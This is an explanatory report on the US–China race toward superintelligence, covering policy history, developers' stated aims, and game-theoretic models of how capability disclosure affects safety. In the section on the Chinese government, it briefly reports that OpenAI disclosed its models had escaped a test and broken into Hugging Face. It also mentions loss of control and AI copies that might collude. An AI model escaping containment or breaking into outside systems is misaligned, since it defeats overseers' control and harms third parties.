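# The US–China race to superintelligence: what developers disclose, what they keep secret, and the risks to money, logistics and military systems

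## The competitors and how the race began

The US–China AI race is the competition between American and Chinese companies, and increasingly between their governments, to build the most capable artificial intelligence. Several of the companies say they are working towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Nobody has built it, but American technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres and the chips inside them. Chinese companies are some months behind, with much less money. Officials in both capitals treat the outcome as a matter of national power.

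A nearer milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans, though definitions vary. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, set the bar for AGI at the most competent humans. They suggest that a superintelligence might be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice. They report that many researchers expect AGI within a decade and that a few think it is already here.

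The step from AGI to superintelligence could be short, because an AGI could do AI research. It might help build a better successor, which would then do the research better still, a process called recursive self-improvement. Some writers conclude that the first country to get there could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to prevail over all rivals whatever they do. This is conjecture, and the sceptics whom Rendall and colleagues cite reply that even brilliant ideas must pass through procurement and production before they change anything. Still, the conjecture explains why people speak of a race to AGI rather than of companies competing to sell software.

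Since September 2026, an American official who speaks of "super intelligence" may mean any AI. On 29 September President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". For now the new term means what "artificial intelligence" already meant in federal law, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). According to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, that definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that humans define, which would seem to include a program that recommends films. Scientists, however, already use the word for AI that beats people at every conceivable task, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) points out. The president's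 science adviser has until late November to propose a new definition, and only Congress can put one into law.

### How a frontier model is made

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. For at least a decade, these companies have used deep learning, in which performance improves steadily with more data and computing power, so they need chips above all. Chan told a House committee in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026) that American data centres are reaching gigawatt scale (roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor) and hold hundreds of thousands of AI accelerators (processors built for the arithmetic of neural networks).

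The developer first uses these chips for pretraining. A neural network is essentially a long list of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. During pretraining, it processes an enormous amount of text and repeatedly predicts the next word fragment. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the numbers slightly to make the correct fragments more likely. The resulting model can continue almost any text but does not reliably do what a user asks. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as writing a program that must pass tests or solving a mathematics problem with a known answer, and the training program strengthens whatever led to success. Much of the model's ability to work through long tasks comes from this stage.

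Before releasing a finished model, a company may let its own staff use it for work such as writing code and running experiments, which the industry calls internal deployment. Meanwhile, testers check the model for dangerous abilities. Most leading American companies then sell access to a model that stays on servers they control, while many Chinese ones publish the weights, so that anyone with enough hardware can run the model and alter it. American developers usually publish a system card at release, which describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Before then, outsiders know little about a model beyond what its developer chooses to tell them.

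### The companies, and the two races

Five American companies matter most. OpenAI started the current boom when it released ChatGPT in November 2022. Researchers who had left OpenAI, alarmed at its pace, founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Google DeepMind makes Gemini. Meta, the owner of Facebook, built the Llama models, which were for a time the standard among open-weight models. Elon Musk's xAI makes Grok.

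The best-known Chinese developers are DeepSeek, a startup; Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company behind the Qwen models; Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi; and Zhipu, now also called Z.ai. Tencent and Huawei sell AI services through their clouds, and Huawei also designs the chips that many Chinese developers hope will replace those of the American company Nvidia.

American companies spend far more on AI than Chinese ones. Alibaba, one of the biggest Chinese spenders, plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years. Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025, and when Chan testified in April 2026, the four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to spend $650 billion that year. Chinese developers have responded by using each chip more efficiently. For example, many of their models activate only a fraction of their parameters for each fragment of text, which reduces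 the computation needed for an answer.

They also use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy some of its abilities. Anthropic has attributed large distillation campaigns to several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek. Chan takes these campaigns seriously but argues that they don't explain all of China's progress. He reasons that distillation improves a model only so far, and that American researchers recognise real innovations in Chinese teams' papers. He puts the best Chinese models several months or more behind the American ones.

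The race involves two contests that are easy to confuse. American companies compete with one another for customers, investors, researchers and chips. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, and if either held back a model for six months, the other would be the first to profit. The United States and China also compete, using trade law, public money and diplomacy. Either contest could continue without the other; OpenAI would still compete with Google, for example, if every Chinese developer closed.

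The contest between the US and China is less symmetrical than the word "race" implies. DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about reaching AGI, but Chan judges that Chinese policymakers aim instead to spread AI through the economy. Rendall and colleagues agree that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

### From the 2017 plan to the chip controls

American fears of losing to China in AI date from July 2017, when China's State Council issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan, in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), describes AI as "a new focus of international competition". It calls for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies by 2025 and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan (roughly $150 billion at the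 time). It includes national defence among the uses of AI, and acknowledges that China lacked high-end chips, among other things.

That admission mattered later, but American readers focused on the plan's date of 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies then used the plan. At a 2018 Senate hearing on the misuse of Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, warned that restrictions on innovations such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Military contractors made a similar case for a larger defence budget, and the Pentagon's request for AI money rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment.

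Much of this was self-interested, and Transformer explains well who stood to gain. It also discloses that its main funder, the foundation once called Open Philanthropy, supported two of the think tanks that shaped the Biden administration's policy. But a warning can be profitable and still be correct, so the history of who promoted the race doesn't show whether China is a serious competitor.

The race became US policy through export controls. Trump's first administration stopped the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making chips for Huawei and kept the most advanced lithography machines, which only the Dutch firm ASML makes, out of China. In October 2022 and again in October 2023, President Joe Biden's administration restricted the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. The controls target chips because a developer cannot train a frontier model without enough of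 them.

Chan thinks the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the longer term. Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023; by 2025 Chinese suppliers held nearly 41% of it. Chinese developers have stayed close behind US developers, probably through efficiency, smuggled chips, computing power rented abroad and distillation. Nobody knows how far behind they would be without the controls.

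ChatGPT appeared a month after Biden's first controls, and the argument for them changed. According to Transformer, three ideas spread among officials: that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would dominate for good. Together, these ideas made coming second look like permanent defeat. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner drew that conclusion in his widely read 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, where he wrote that the free world's survival was at stake and called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and power. He then started a hedge fund that invests in energy companies, chips and data centres.

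### From a "Manhattan Project" to a refusal to slow down

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first recommendation in its annual report, *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 members voted for. The commission proposed multiyear government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the secretary of defense to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the higher of two priority grades under which suppliers must fill certain government orders ahead of others.

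The commissioners define AGI in two different ways in the same sentence, as AI "as good as or better than" humans in all cognitive domains and as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The second definition is close to what researchers mean by superintelligence. If Congress had followed the commission's advice, it would have funded a race to superintelligence under the name of AGI, modelled on the original atomic bomb programme. The commission cannot make Congress act, but its wish to get ahead of China had broad support in both parties, according to Axios (2025).

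Two months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model good enough to shake the assumption that the United States was safely ahead. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, told his colleagues that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957, as Liu and Widder recount in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (2026). On the day R1 was released, Trump, newly back in office, revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

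Trump's own programme, America's AI Action Plan, followed in July 2025. It identified nearly a hundred federal actions to speed up innovation, build infrastructure at home and lead in international diplomacy and security, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). At an event that month called "Winning the AI Race", Trump promised that America would win. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* questioned what there was to win, presenting the race as "a convenient fiction that marshals money and minds". It argued that the builders of the atomic bomb and the planners of the moon landing knew what would count as success, but that nobody in AI has named a finish line, and that new methods spread so fast that a lead is worth little.

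The argument that the race has no finish line is a good one, but the argument that methods spread is weaker because it assumes progress will stay gradual enough for the follower to keep up. People who believe AGI will arrive suddenly reject that assumption.

In June 2026 Trump signed another executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which credits American leadership partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". But in September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and long an advocate of tight chip controls, called for the race to slow down in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Trump rejected the idea, proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as quoted by Rendall and colleagues. On 29 September, the day of the "Super Intelligence" order, he and the leaders of six technology companies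 signed voluntary commitments on controls and audits, and the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (2026).

Amodei's essay also shows how the race between companies has become tied to the race between countries. He wants American companies to slow down, but by no more than their lead over China allows, since otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead the US would need before slowing down, and getting no clear answer. If no lead is ever large enough, Amodei's proposal would in practice mean never slowing down.

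Liu and Widder still ask how real the race is, and the question deserves scrutiny. But companies and governments are already acting as if it is real, and their decisions have effects even if they are wrong. A company that fears a competitor may not disclose how capable its unreleased models are, how well it can control them and what has gone wrong. If one side pulled far ahead quickly, what would that endanger in the systems that move money and goods, and in the armed forces that now deter each other?

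## What the two sides say they are trying to build

### American companies and their government

In a September 2026 post titled *Research acceleration*, OpenAI gave March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher. It said it had already reached an earlier goal, an "automated research intern" that does well-defined tasks lasting a few days under human direction. An automated researcher would not have to be superintelligent, but one that needed no people could start recursive self-improvement.

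Meta names superintelligence as its goal. Zuckerberg defines it as "AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way", according to Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*, and Meta talks of using it to discover medicines, speed up engineering and personalise education. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving". He also warned that humanity could lose control of AI that improves itself without constraints, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported. He urged the whole industry to leave its "default path" and rethink the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable.

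Tim Genewein, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a more concrete test for superintelligence in an essay on what might follow AGI. It would reliably outperform large teams of specialists on tasks that take people years. According to *Что будет после AGI* (2026), a Russian summary of the essay, he sees four routes to superintelligence. Developers could keep enlarging models and their training data, though good data is running short and the returns are falling. They could find new methods, since today's models are still poor at learning continuously. They could organise millions of copies of an AGI into something like a company, though the copies might fail to coordinate or might collude. Or AI could improve its own code, training methods and chips.

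Genewein also expects intellectual work to become far cheaper. Computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year, and the efficiency of training algorithms by a factor of three to six. Even at the low end, the combined gain is a factor of 4.5 a year, or more than a million over ten years. If that rate continued, a task that needs $1 billion of computing today would need less than $1,000 of it by then. This extrapolates from past trends, and Genewein accepts that scale alone may not produce every ability that superintelligence needs.

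The essay is one researcher's view, but Google's leaders have begun to talk in similar terms. Co-founder Sergey Brin said on 14 October 2026 that Google was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill". Two weeks later, chief executive Sundar Pichai told investors he expected RSI to speed up Google's work further over the next twelve months, according to The Random Archivist's *2027*, a personal newsletter.

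Anthropic says it is handing a growing share of its development work to AI agents. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also has a political goal for the technology. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* described an "entente strategy", in which allied democracies would build powerful AI quickly and restrict their rivals' access to chips. According to Transformer's summary, authoritarian countries could then adopt liberal democracy in return for AI's economic benefits, or face a militarily superior alliance. Amodei has since called for a slower pace, but only as far as the US can slow down without losing its lead.

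The US government says it aims to stay ahead of China. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, estimated the US lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts" (Rodriguez, *China's AI runs on American chips*). At a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump called the United States "the world leader in superintelligence (SI)" and promised to resist anything that would "control or stifle SI" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). Given his own order on the term "superintelligence", he was claiming that the US leads in AI, not that it has built superintelligence.

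### The Chinese government

China's main AI programme, the AI Plus initiative, aims to spread the use of AI across industry, logistics, medicine, education and government. The State Council published it in August 2025. AI devices, agents and applications are to reach 70% penetration across the economy by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to Vedomosti's *Коммунисты и ИИ* (2026). The targets don't include a figure for how capable the AI must be, so China could in principle meet both with the models it already has.

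Party writers have supplied a theory for the programme. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), a set of essays in the Party theory magazine Hongqi Wengao, Yang Jianlei argues that people want AI to be a technical system that extends human abilities, not a separate "mind". In Marxist terms, he classes it as a new tool of production. This appears to reject superintelligence as an aim. But Yang also regrets that China has been a follower in AI, good at improving other people's ideas, and he wants it to lead. He names China's dependence on foreign high-end training chips as the main technical bottleneck.

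China's president, Xi Jinping, told an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that "we should ensure that AI is always under human control" and that countries should not overstretch the idea of national security in AI. Mint (2026), carrying a Wall Street Journal report, interpreted the second remark as a criticism of American chip controls. A week after the speech, Zhong (2026) developed both themes in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, published on the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal. Zhong called loss of control a real risk and cited an American accident as an example. OpenAI had disclosed that month that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. He blamed an American approach that leaves AI to the market and pays too little attention to safety.

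Chinese officials took a more competitive tone in September. On the 13th, the day after Amodei called for a slower pace, state media published an article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. Chen described AI as the "core engine of a new round of technological revolution" and the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States. He listed threats to Party rule, critical infrastructure, data and the military, especially where foreign adversaries exploit AI. The next day, a foreign ministry spokesman dismissed American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" meant to hold back a rival.

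In mid-November, *Qiushi* ran an article on what would happen if AI capability suddenly took off. Its author warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in an outlet that authoritative, according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong forum post by jacquesthibs (2026).

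It is unclear how much the article reveals about policy. Its key term, 智能爆发, can mean "intelligence explosion", but some Chinese readers read it as the looser "intelligence burst". The British mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea of a runaway intelligence explosion in 1965, and the usual Chinese phrase for it ends in a different character. The warning about human survival is serious under either translation. More important, some readers may take the article as the journal's own view, and the author does not call for China to slow down. The leadership may be preparing officials for a change of policy, or it may have let a journal discuss a danger that much of the world was discussing that autumn.

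### The Chinese companies

Chinese developers talk about AGI more freely than their government does. In November 2025 Chen Deli of DeepSeek told a conference in Wuzhen that AI could eliminate most jobs within 10 to 20 years. He added that one might judge the AI revolution's success by whether it replaced the great majority of jobs, which is close to a definition of AGI. In June 2026 Semafor reported that DeepSeek hoped to at least double every department and become a "driving force" in AGI, and that Zhipu would spend the proceeds of its domestic share listing on pursuing AGI. Semafor describes AGI as AI that exceeds human capabilities and Mint describes it as systems that think like humans, so it is unclear from their coverage how far either company means to go.

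Of the Chinese companies, Zhipu has stated aims closest to those of the American developers. In July 2026 its co-founder Tang Jie told employees that the company would spend two years on a "Touch High Project" to build AI systems that improve themselves. He also promised billions of dollars for "extreme safety governance", including research into how AI makes decisions. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". His impression is that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but have not yet thought much about superintelligence. The quotations fit that impression, but anyone who expects AI to improve itself repeatedly has already accepted the usual argument for expecting superintelligence.

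### Is China racing to superintelligence?

In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, a 2025 article for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke argue that most of Beijing's influential advisers see today's methods as a promising but probably inadequate step towards AGI. They write that China's top leaders have not made AGI a national priority and may not even want it. The leaders' plans concern economic growth, especially the shift away from low-cost exports. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project for AGI. They think American companies are racing to build AGI.

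Chan reached a similar conclusion in a Brookings discussion, *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (Hass, Chan and Edelman, 2026). He described Chinese policymakers as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". In his view, they believe AI will transform the economy, as they believed computers and the internet would, but they do not organise policy around a machine that can do everything. State funding partly supports this view. Chan told Congress that AI for robots and other machines is a priority of the latest five-year plan and a key target of a new $138 billion state venture fund. Rendall and colleagues, who take the dangers of a race very seriously, agree with him.

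The contrary case began as a prediction. In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner wrote that once the Chinese Communist Party "wakes up to AGI" it has a clear path to being competitive, unless American laboratories greatly improve their security. His argument did not depend on China already racing, which would have been hard to show in 2024.

More of the evidence now supports his view. When Anthropic released Mythos, a model that finds security flaws automatically, Beijing reacted with alarm and pushed Chinese companies to match it. Zhipu claimed in August 2026 to have done so. In October the Party and the State Council issued guidelines for an integrated national computing network, and a week later *Qiushi* carried an article by the network scientist Liu Yunjie, who called computing power "a matter of national security". Ginger River's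 *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power* quotes Liu on tests in which developers trained a model across sites 2,000 kilometres apart at 98% of the efficiency of a single site. If that result holds for large models, China could pool scattered chips for one big training run.

Some Chinese researchers feel they are in a race. Liu Shengyu, who writes low-level code at DeepSeek, blogged in September that AI would probably match him at his speciality within a year. He reasoned that if he slowed down, other companies' models would end his career anyway, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". In the same post, translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), Liu says that he does not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI.

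Companies can also join the race by imitating others. At a Beijing summit in January 2026, Tencent's Yao Shunyu said that Chinese researchers prefer problems already shown to be solvable, and can usually solve them within months. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) reports that he worries too few people in China take big risks. If he is right, Chinese companies are unlikely to reach self-improving AI first, but very likely to pursue it as soon as an American company shows that it works.

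Much of the disagreement comes from treating "China" as one actor and from mixing evidence from different dates. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke were describing the Chinese government in 2025, and nothing published since shows that Beijing has adopted superintelligence as a goal. But Zhipu, a Chinese company, has told its staff that it is working on recursive self-improvement, a statement as direct as anything OpenAI has announced. On current evidence, China's government is racing to spread AI and make its own chips, while at least one of the country's leading developers has begun to take the same approach as the American companies.

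Even this does not settle the argument most often heard in Washington. Thompson (2026) lays out its steps in *How China Thinks About AI*: America must slow down before AI escapes human control; it can't slow down unless China does; China won't; so America can't. The argument requires only that China refuse to slow down, and the foreign ministry's reply in September suggests that it does. A country that isn't racing to superintelligence can still refuse because it is behind and suspects the proposal is a trick.

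### The race as a sales pitch

American companies had reasons to describe China as racing, whether or not it was. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim, one of whom described their work in Transformer, found that technology companies invoked a race with China to support policies ranging from export controls to military contracts to lighter regulation. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". He had earlier told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale received a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Palantir, whose chief executive has argued that either "we own AI" or China and Russia will, won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

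OpenAI has used the threat more broadly. In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write that companies have asked for new energy infrastructure, an end to state AI laws and access to copyrighted data, arguing that otherwise, in OpenAI's words, "America loses". Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that people in Washington can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done.

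None of this shows that the companies invented the threat, or that the contracts would have gone elsewhere without it. Ó hÉigeartaigh is a leading proponent of the claim that China is not racing, so his argument about the companies is not independent of that claim. If he is wrong about China, much of what looks like manipulation would be ordinary advice that happened to make the companies money.

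The Transformer account concedes, with good reason, that some advocates are "true believers with legitimate concerns". Companies such as OpenAI were talking about AGI in their founding documents, and R. David Edelman, once a White House cyber official, told Hass and colleagues that AGI is these companies' reason for existing. An outside report, *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), likewise concluded that private American laboratories believe they are about to build superintelligence, and that they could be right. Someone who believes that and distrusts the Chinese government would lobby for chip controls even without expecting a contract. Edelman thinks that in the United States the race is largely an after-the-fact justification for policy, but that it is "more baked into the dynamic in China". If so, Washington may be exaggerating a real race for its own purposes.

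Chinese commentators view American warnings with the same suspicion. Huxiu's *递归自我改进（RSI）成为AI新热词* (2026) argues that OpenAI and Anthropic call for safety audits because only rich companies can afford them, and that talk of danger helps to raise money for still larger models. It adds that Nvidia attacks the same warnings to protect its chip sales. These claims may be true, but if calls to speed up and calls to slow down are both self-interested, we can't use self-interest to judge which speaker is sincere.

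### Why stated goals are weak evidence

A statement of aims is written for a particular audience. Zhipu's promise to pursue AGI was part of the case for buying its shares. DeepSeek needs recruits, and ambitious researchers want to work on ambitious projects. Beijing Review's *Adapting to Change, Acting by Circumstances* (2026), which presents Xi's AI policy as open and cooperative, reached foreign readers through an American press-release service. Wang called for victory in an AI war when he ran a Pentagon contractor, and later called for a change of course when he worked at Meta. He may have changed his mind, but his public statements don't show whether he did.

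Readers also mistake ambition for achievement, and Qian finds the same mistake throughout American writing on Chinese AI. She reports that DeepSeek had one-twentieth as many staff as Anthropic at the end of 2025. DeepSeek hopes to double in size, which would give it about a tenth of the staff Anthropic had then.

Silence is no more reliable as evidence of what China is building. The weight of Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's "no signs" depends on how well China could hide a secret superintelligence programme. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that one exists, and that it would have an 80% chance of escaping notice. If she looks and finds nothing, her estimate should fall only to about 8%. If the programme would have just a 20% chance of escaping notice, her estimate should fall to about 2%. An office of theorists is easy to hide, but a large programme would be harder to conceal because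 a frontier training run needs a great many advanced chips, which China is short of and which American officials try to track.

What developers do is therefore better evidence of their aims than what they say. On the American side, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, examined non-public data from Anthropic and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration in the company's progress, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*. Even as a guess, that estimate is better evidence about recursive self-improvement than any mission statement.

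China's aims are harder to infer from its conduct, because widespread use of AI and superintelligence both depend on the same key inputs. Chan, who denies that Beijing is pursuing AGI, also says that it is running a "Manhattan Project-like program" to make its own chips. The government would need that programme whether it wanted AI in every factory and hospital or planned to build superintelligence without announcing it.

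## Why rivalry changes what a developer discloses: the formal models

Whatever a developer tells the public, it also tells its rivals. Capability disclosure reveals how capable a company's models are, including unreleased ones, and helps competitors judge whether they are winning. Safety-status disclosure covers how well the company can control those models, what its tests found and what has gone wrong, which helps competitors judge how much risk it is taking. Game theorists have studied how rivals would use such knowledge if they wanted both to win and to avoid a disaster. Their game-theoretic models are much too simple to predict how the race will end, but they help show when openness would make it safer or more dangerous.

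### A race in which safety costs speed

Much of this work builds on *Racing to the Precipice*, a short Oxford paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013). It models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is a random number between 0 and some maximum, μ. It then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. Precautions therefore slow a team down, and complete safety lowers its score by one point.

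Only the winner builds its AI. The project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own project succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity and runs from 0 to 1. A team with zero enmity doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

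The maximum μ determines how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. If μ is 10, a team that skips every precaution gains only one point, while capabilities typically differ by several. If μ is close to zero, the teams are almost equally capable and whoever takes the most risk wins, so in equilibrium nobody takes any precautions.

An equilibrium here means a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing its own. Armstrong and colleagues calculated it for three settings. With two teams, their results are:

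- If neither team knows any capability, even its own, both choose a safety level of μ/2e.
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses c/(1 + e).
- If both teams know both capabilities, the leader chooses Δ/e, where Δ is its lead in capability.

Whenever one of these formulas gives a number above 1, the team chooses complete safety.

### Two teams, worked through

Suppose that enmity is 1 and μ is 2. Team A has a capability of 1.5 and team B has 1.2.

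If neither knows this, the first formula gives 2/2 = 1, so both teams are completely safe, and A wins with no risk of disaster. Neither team knows whether it is ahead or behind, so cutting corners might gain it nothing, and would make its own AI more dangerous if it won.

If each team knows only its own capability, A chooses a safety level of 0.75 and B chooses 0.6. Their scores are also 0.75 and 0.6, so A wins with a 25% risk of disaster.

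If both capabilities are public, A knows that B is only 0.3 behind. B would get nothing from A's success, so it is willing to drop all its precautions and reach a score of 1.2. To stay in front, A has to match that score by lowering its safety level to 0.3. A still wins, but the risk of disaster is now 70%.

Now suppose B's capability is only 0.3. With private information, A would still choose 0.75, because it can't see how weak B is. With public information, A sees that B could not catch up even by dropping every precaution, so it chooses complete safety and the risk falls from 25% to zero.

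The paper's formulas also give the average risk over all the capabilities that the two teams might have:

| What the teams know | Enmity 1, μ = 2 | Enmity 0.5, μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 42% |

When enmity is 1 and μ is 2, making capabilities public makes exactly half of all races safer, namely those in which the weaker team has less than half the capability of the stronger one. The other half become more dangerous, and danger rises on average because safety has an upper limit. The stronger team is completely safe once it leads by one point, so a larger lead adds no safety, but below one point a narrower lead always makes it take more risk.

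Armstrong and colleagues call this "the curse of too much information" and offer another explanation for it. When information is private, only weak teams take large risks, so the winner is reckless only if every team is weak. When it is public, the leader takes a large risk whenever the second team is close behind, which is much more likely when μ is large. But the second column shows that with less enmity and a smaller μ, the race is safer when both capabilities are public than when each team knows only its own.

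The paper's abstract overstates the result by claiming that danger increases the more teams know about each other. The formulas support a narrower claim, that it is always at least as safe for no team to know anything, even its own capability. That may have been realistic in 2013, when, according to the paper, researchers knew their own resources but had little idea how hard AI would be to build. Companies that measure every new model cannot return to that state. They can now only choose between keeping what they know private and making it public, and the model does not show that either is safer in general.

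The number of teams can matter more than what they know. When five teams compete instead of two, with enmity at 1 and μ at 2, the average risk is 60% with no information and about 67% in each of the other settings. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to merge. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita and others, 2026) presents a model in which splitting an industry's fixed resources among more developers similarly shifts them towards speed.

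### What if the best team can lose?

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins, and winning is worth a great deal. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the belief that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage the "dominance doctrine". Under the "replacement doctrine", AI is expected to take over much human work without letting anyone prevail over all rivals. If the replacement doctrine is right, losing would be much less harmful, enmity would be lower and teams would be less tempted to cut corners.

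*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps the prize from the 2013 model but makes the winner depend partly on luck. Two states compete, and a parameter called decisiveness sets how reliably the better performer wins. A state whose score is 0.3 higher than its rival's wins 57% of the time at a decisiveness of 1, 86% at 6 and 95% at 10. At infinite decisiveness the better performer always wins, and the model becomes the 2013 one.

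When luck matters a lot, cutting corners adds little to a state's chance of winning, so states are more careful. This affects public races most, because close rivals in them see each other and react. With enmity of 0.9 and μ of 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge above a decisiveness of about 6, and safer below it. The gap at high decisiveness may not be large, since the 2013 formulas, which describe the extreme case, give a risk of about 49% in both settings for the same values.

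It is unclear how decisive the race to build superintelligence is. The importance of computing power makes it fairly predictable who will be ahead, but new methods are harder to predict. Emery-Xu and colleagues warned in 2023 that hype about rapid, certain progress could lead states to take needless risks, because states act on how decisive they believe the race to be. They also cited forecasts that human-level AI was decades away, which now look dated, but the warning doesn't depend on them. Officials convinced that a lead of a few months will decide everything will act as if the race is highly decisive, whether or not it is.

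Emery-Xu and colleagues also relaxed the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser tests dangerous technology too, some of the benefit of each side's precautions goes to the other side, so both take fewer precautions. Developers test and use many powerful models before anyone wins, so this version seems closer to real AI development than one in which a single winner runs a single test.

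### Does safety always slow a developer down?

Most of these models assume that precautions reduce performance. For example, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a model of a possible moratorium on superintelligence, calls safety "a tax on capability". In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2013 paper, imagines a control method that takes six months to build and test after the rest of an AI is finished. A developer with a one-year lead could add the method and stay ahead, but one with a one-month lead would lose its lead by waiting. A method that made an AI run a hundred times slower would cause the same difficulty.

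Some safety work makes products better, however. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, came partly from research on keeping AI under control. According to Amadori and colleagues, it also made chatbots such as ChatGPT possible. A company needs no encouragement to use a safety method that improves its product. The 2013 model is about the other methods, which take extra time or reduce performance and which a competitor could skip.

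Racing may also make it harder to invent good safety methods. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that faster development leaves less time to study AI at each level of capability, and that competition draws people and AI systems away from safety research. In the 2013 model, a team can always achieve complete safety by giving up enough speed. If this argument is right, developers in a fast race may not have that option.

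### What if rivals can respond to each other?

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose once, simultaneously, and cannot make agreements, though they would often be better off if they could. For example, suppose A and B again have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, but enmity is now 0.5. If capabilities are public, A's safety level is 0.6, and the payoffs are 0.6 for A and 0.3 for B. If both promised to be completely safe, A would get 1 and B 0.5.

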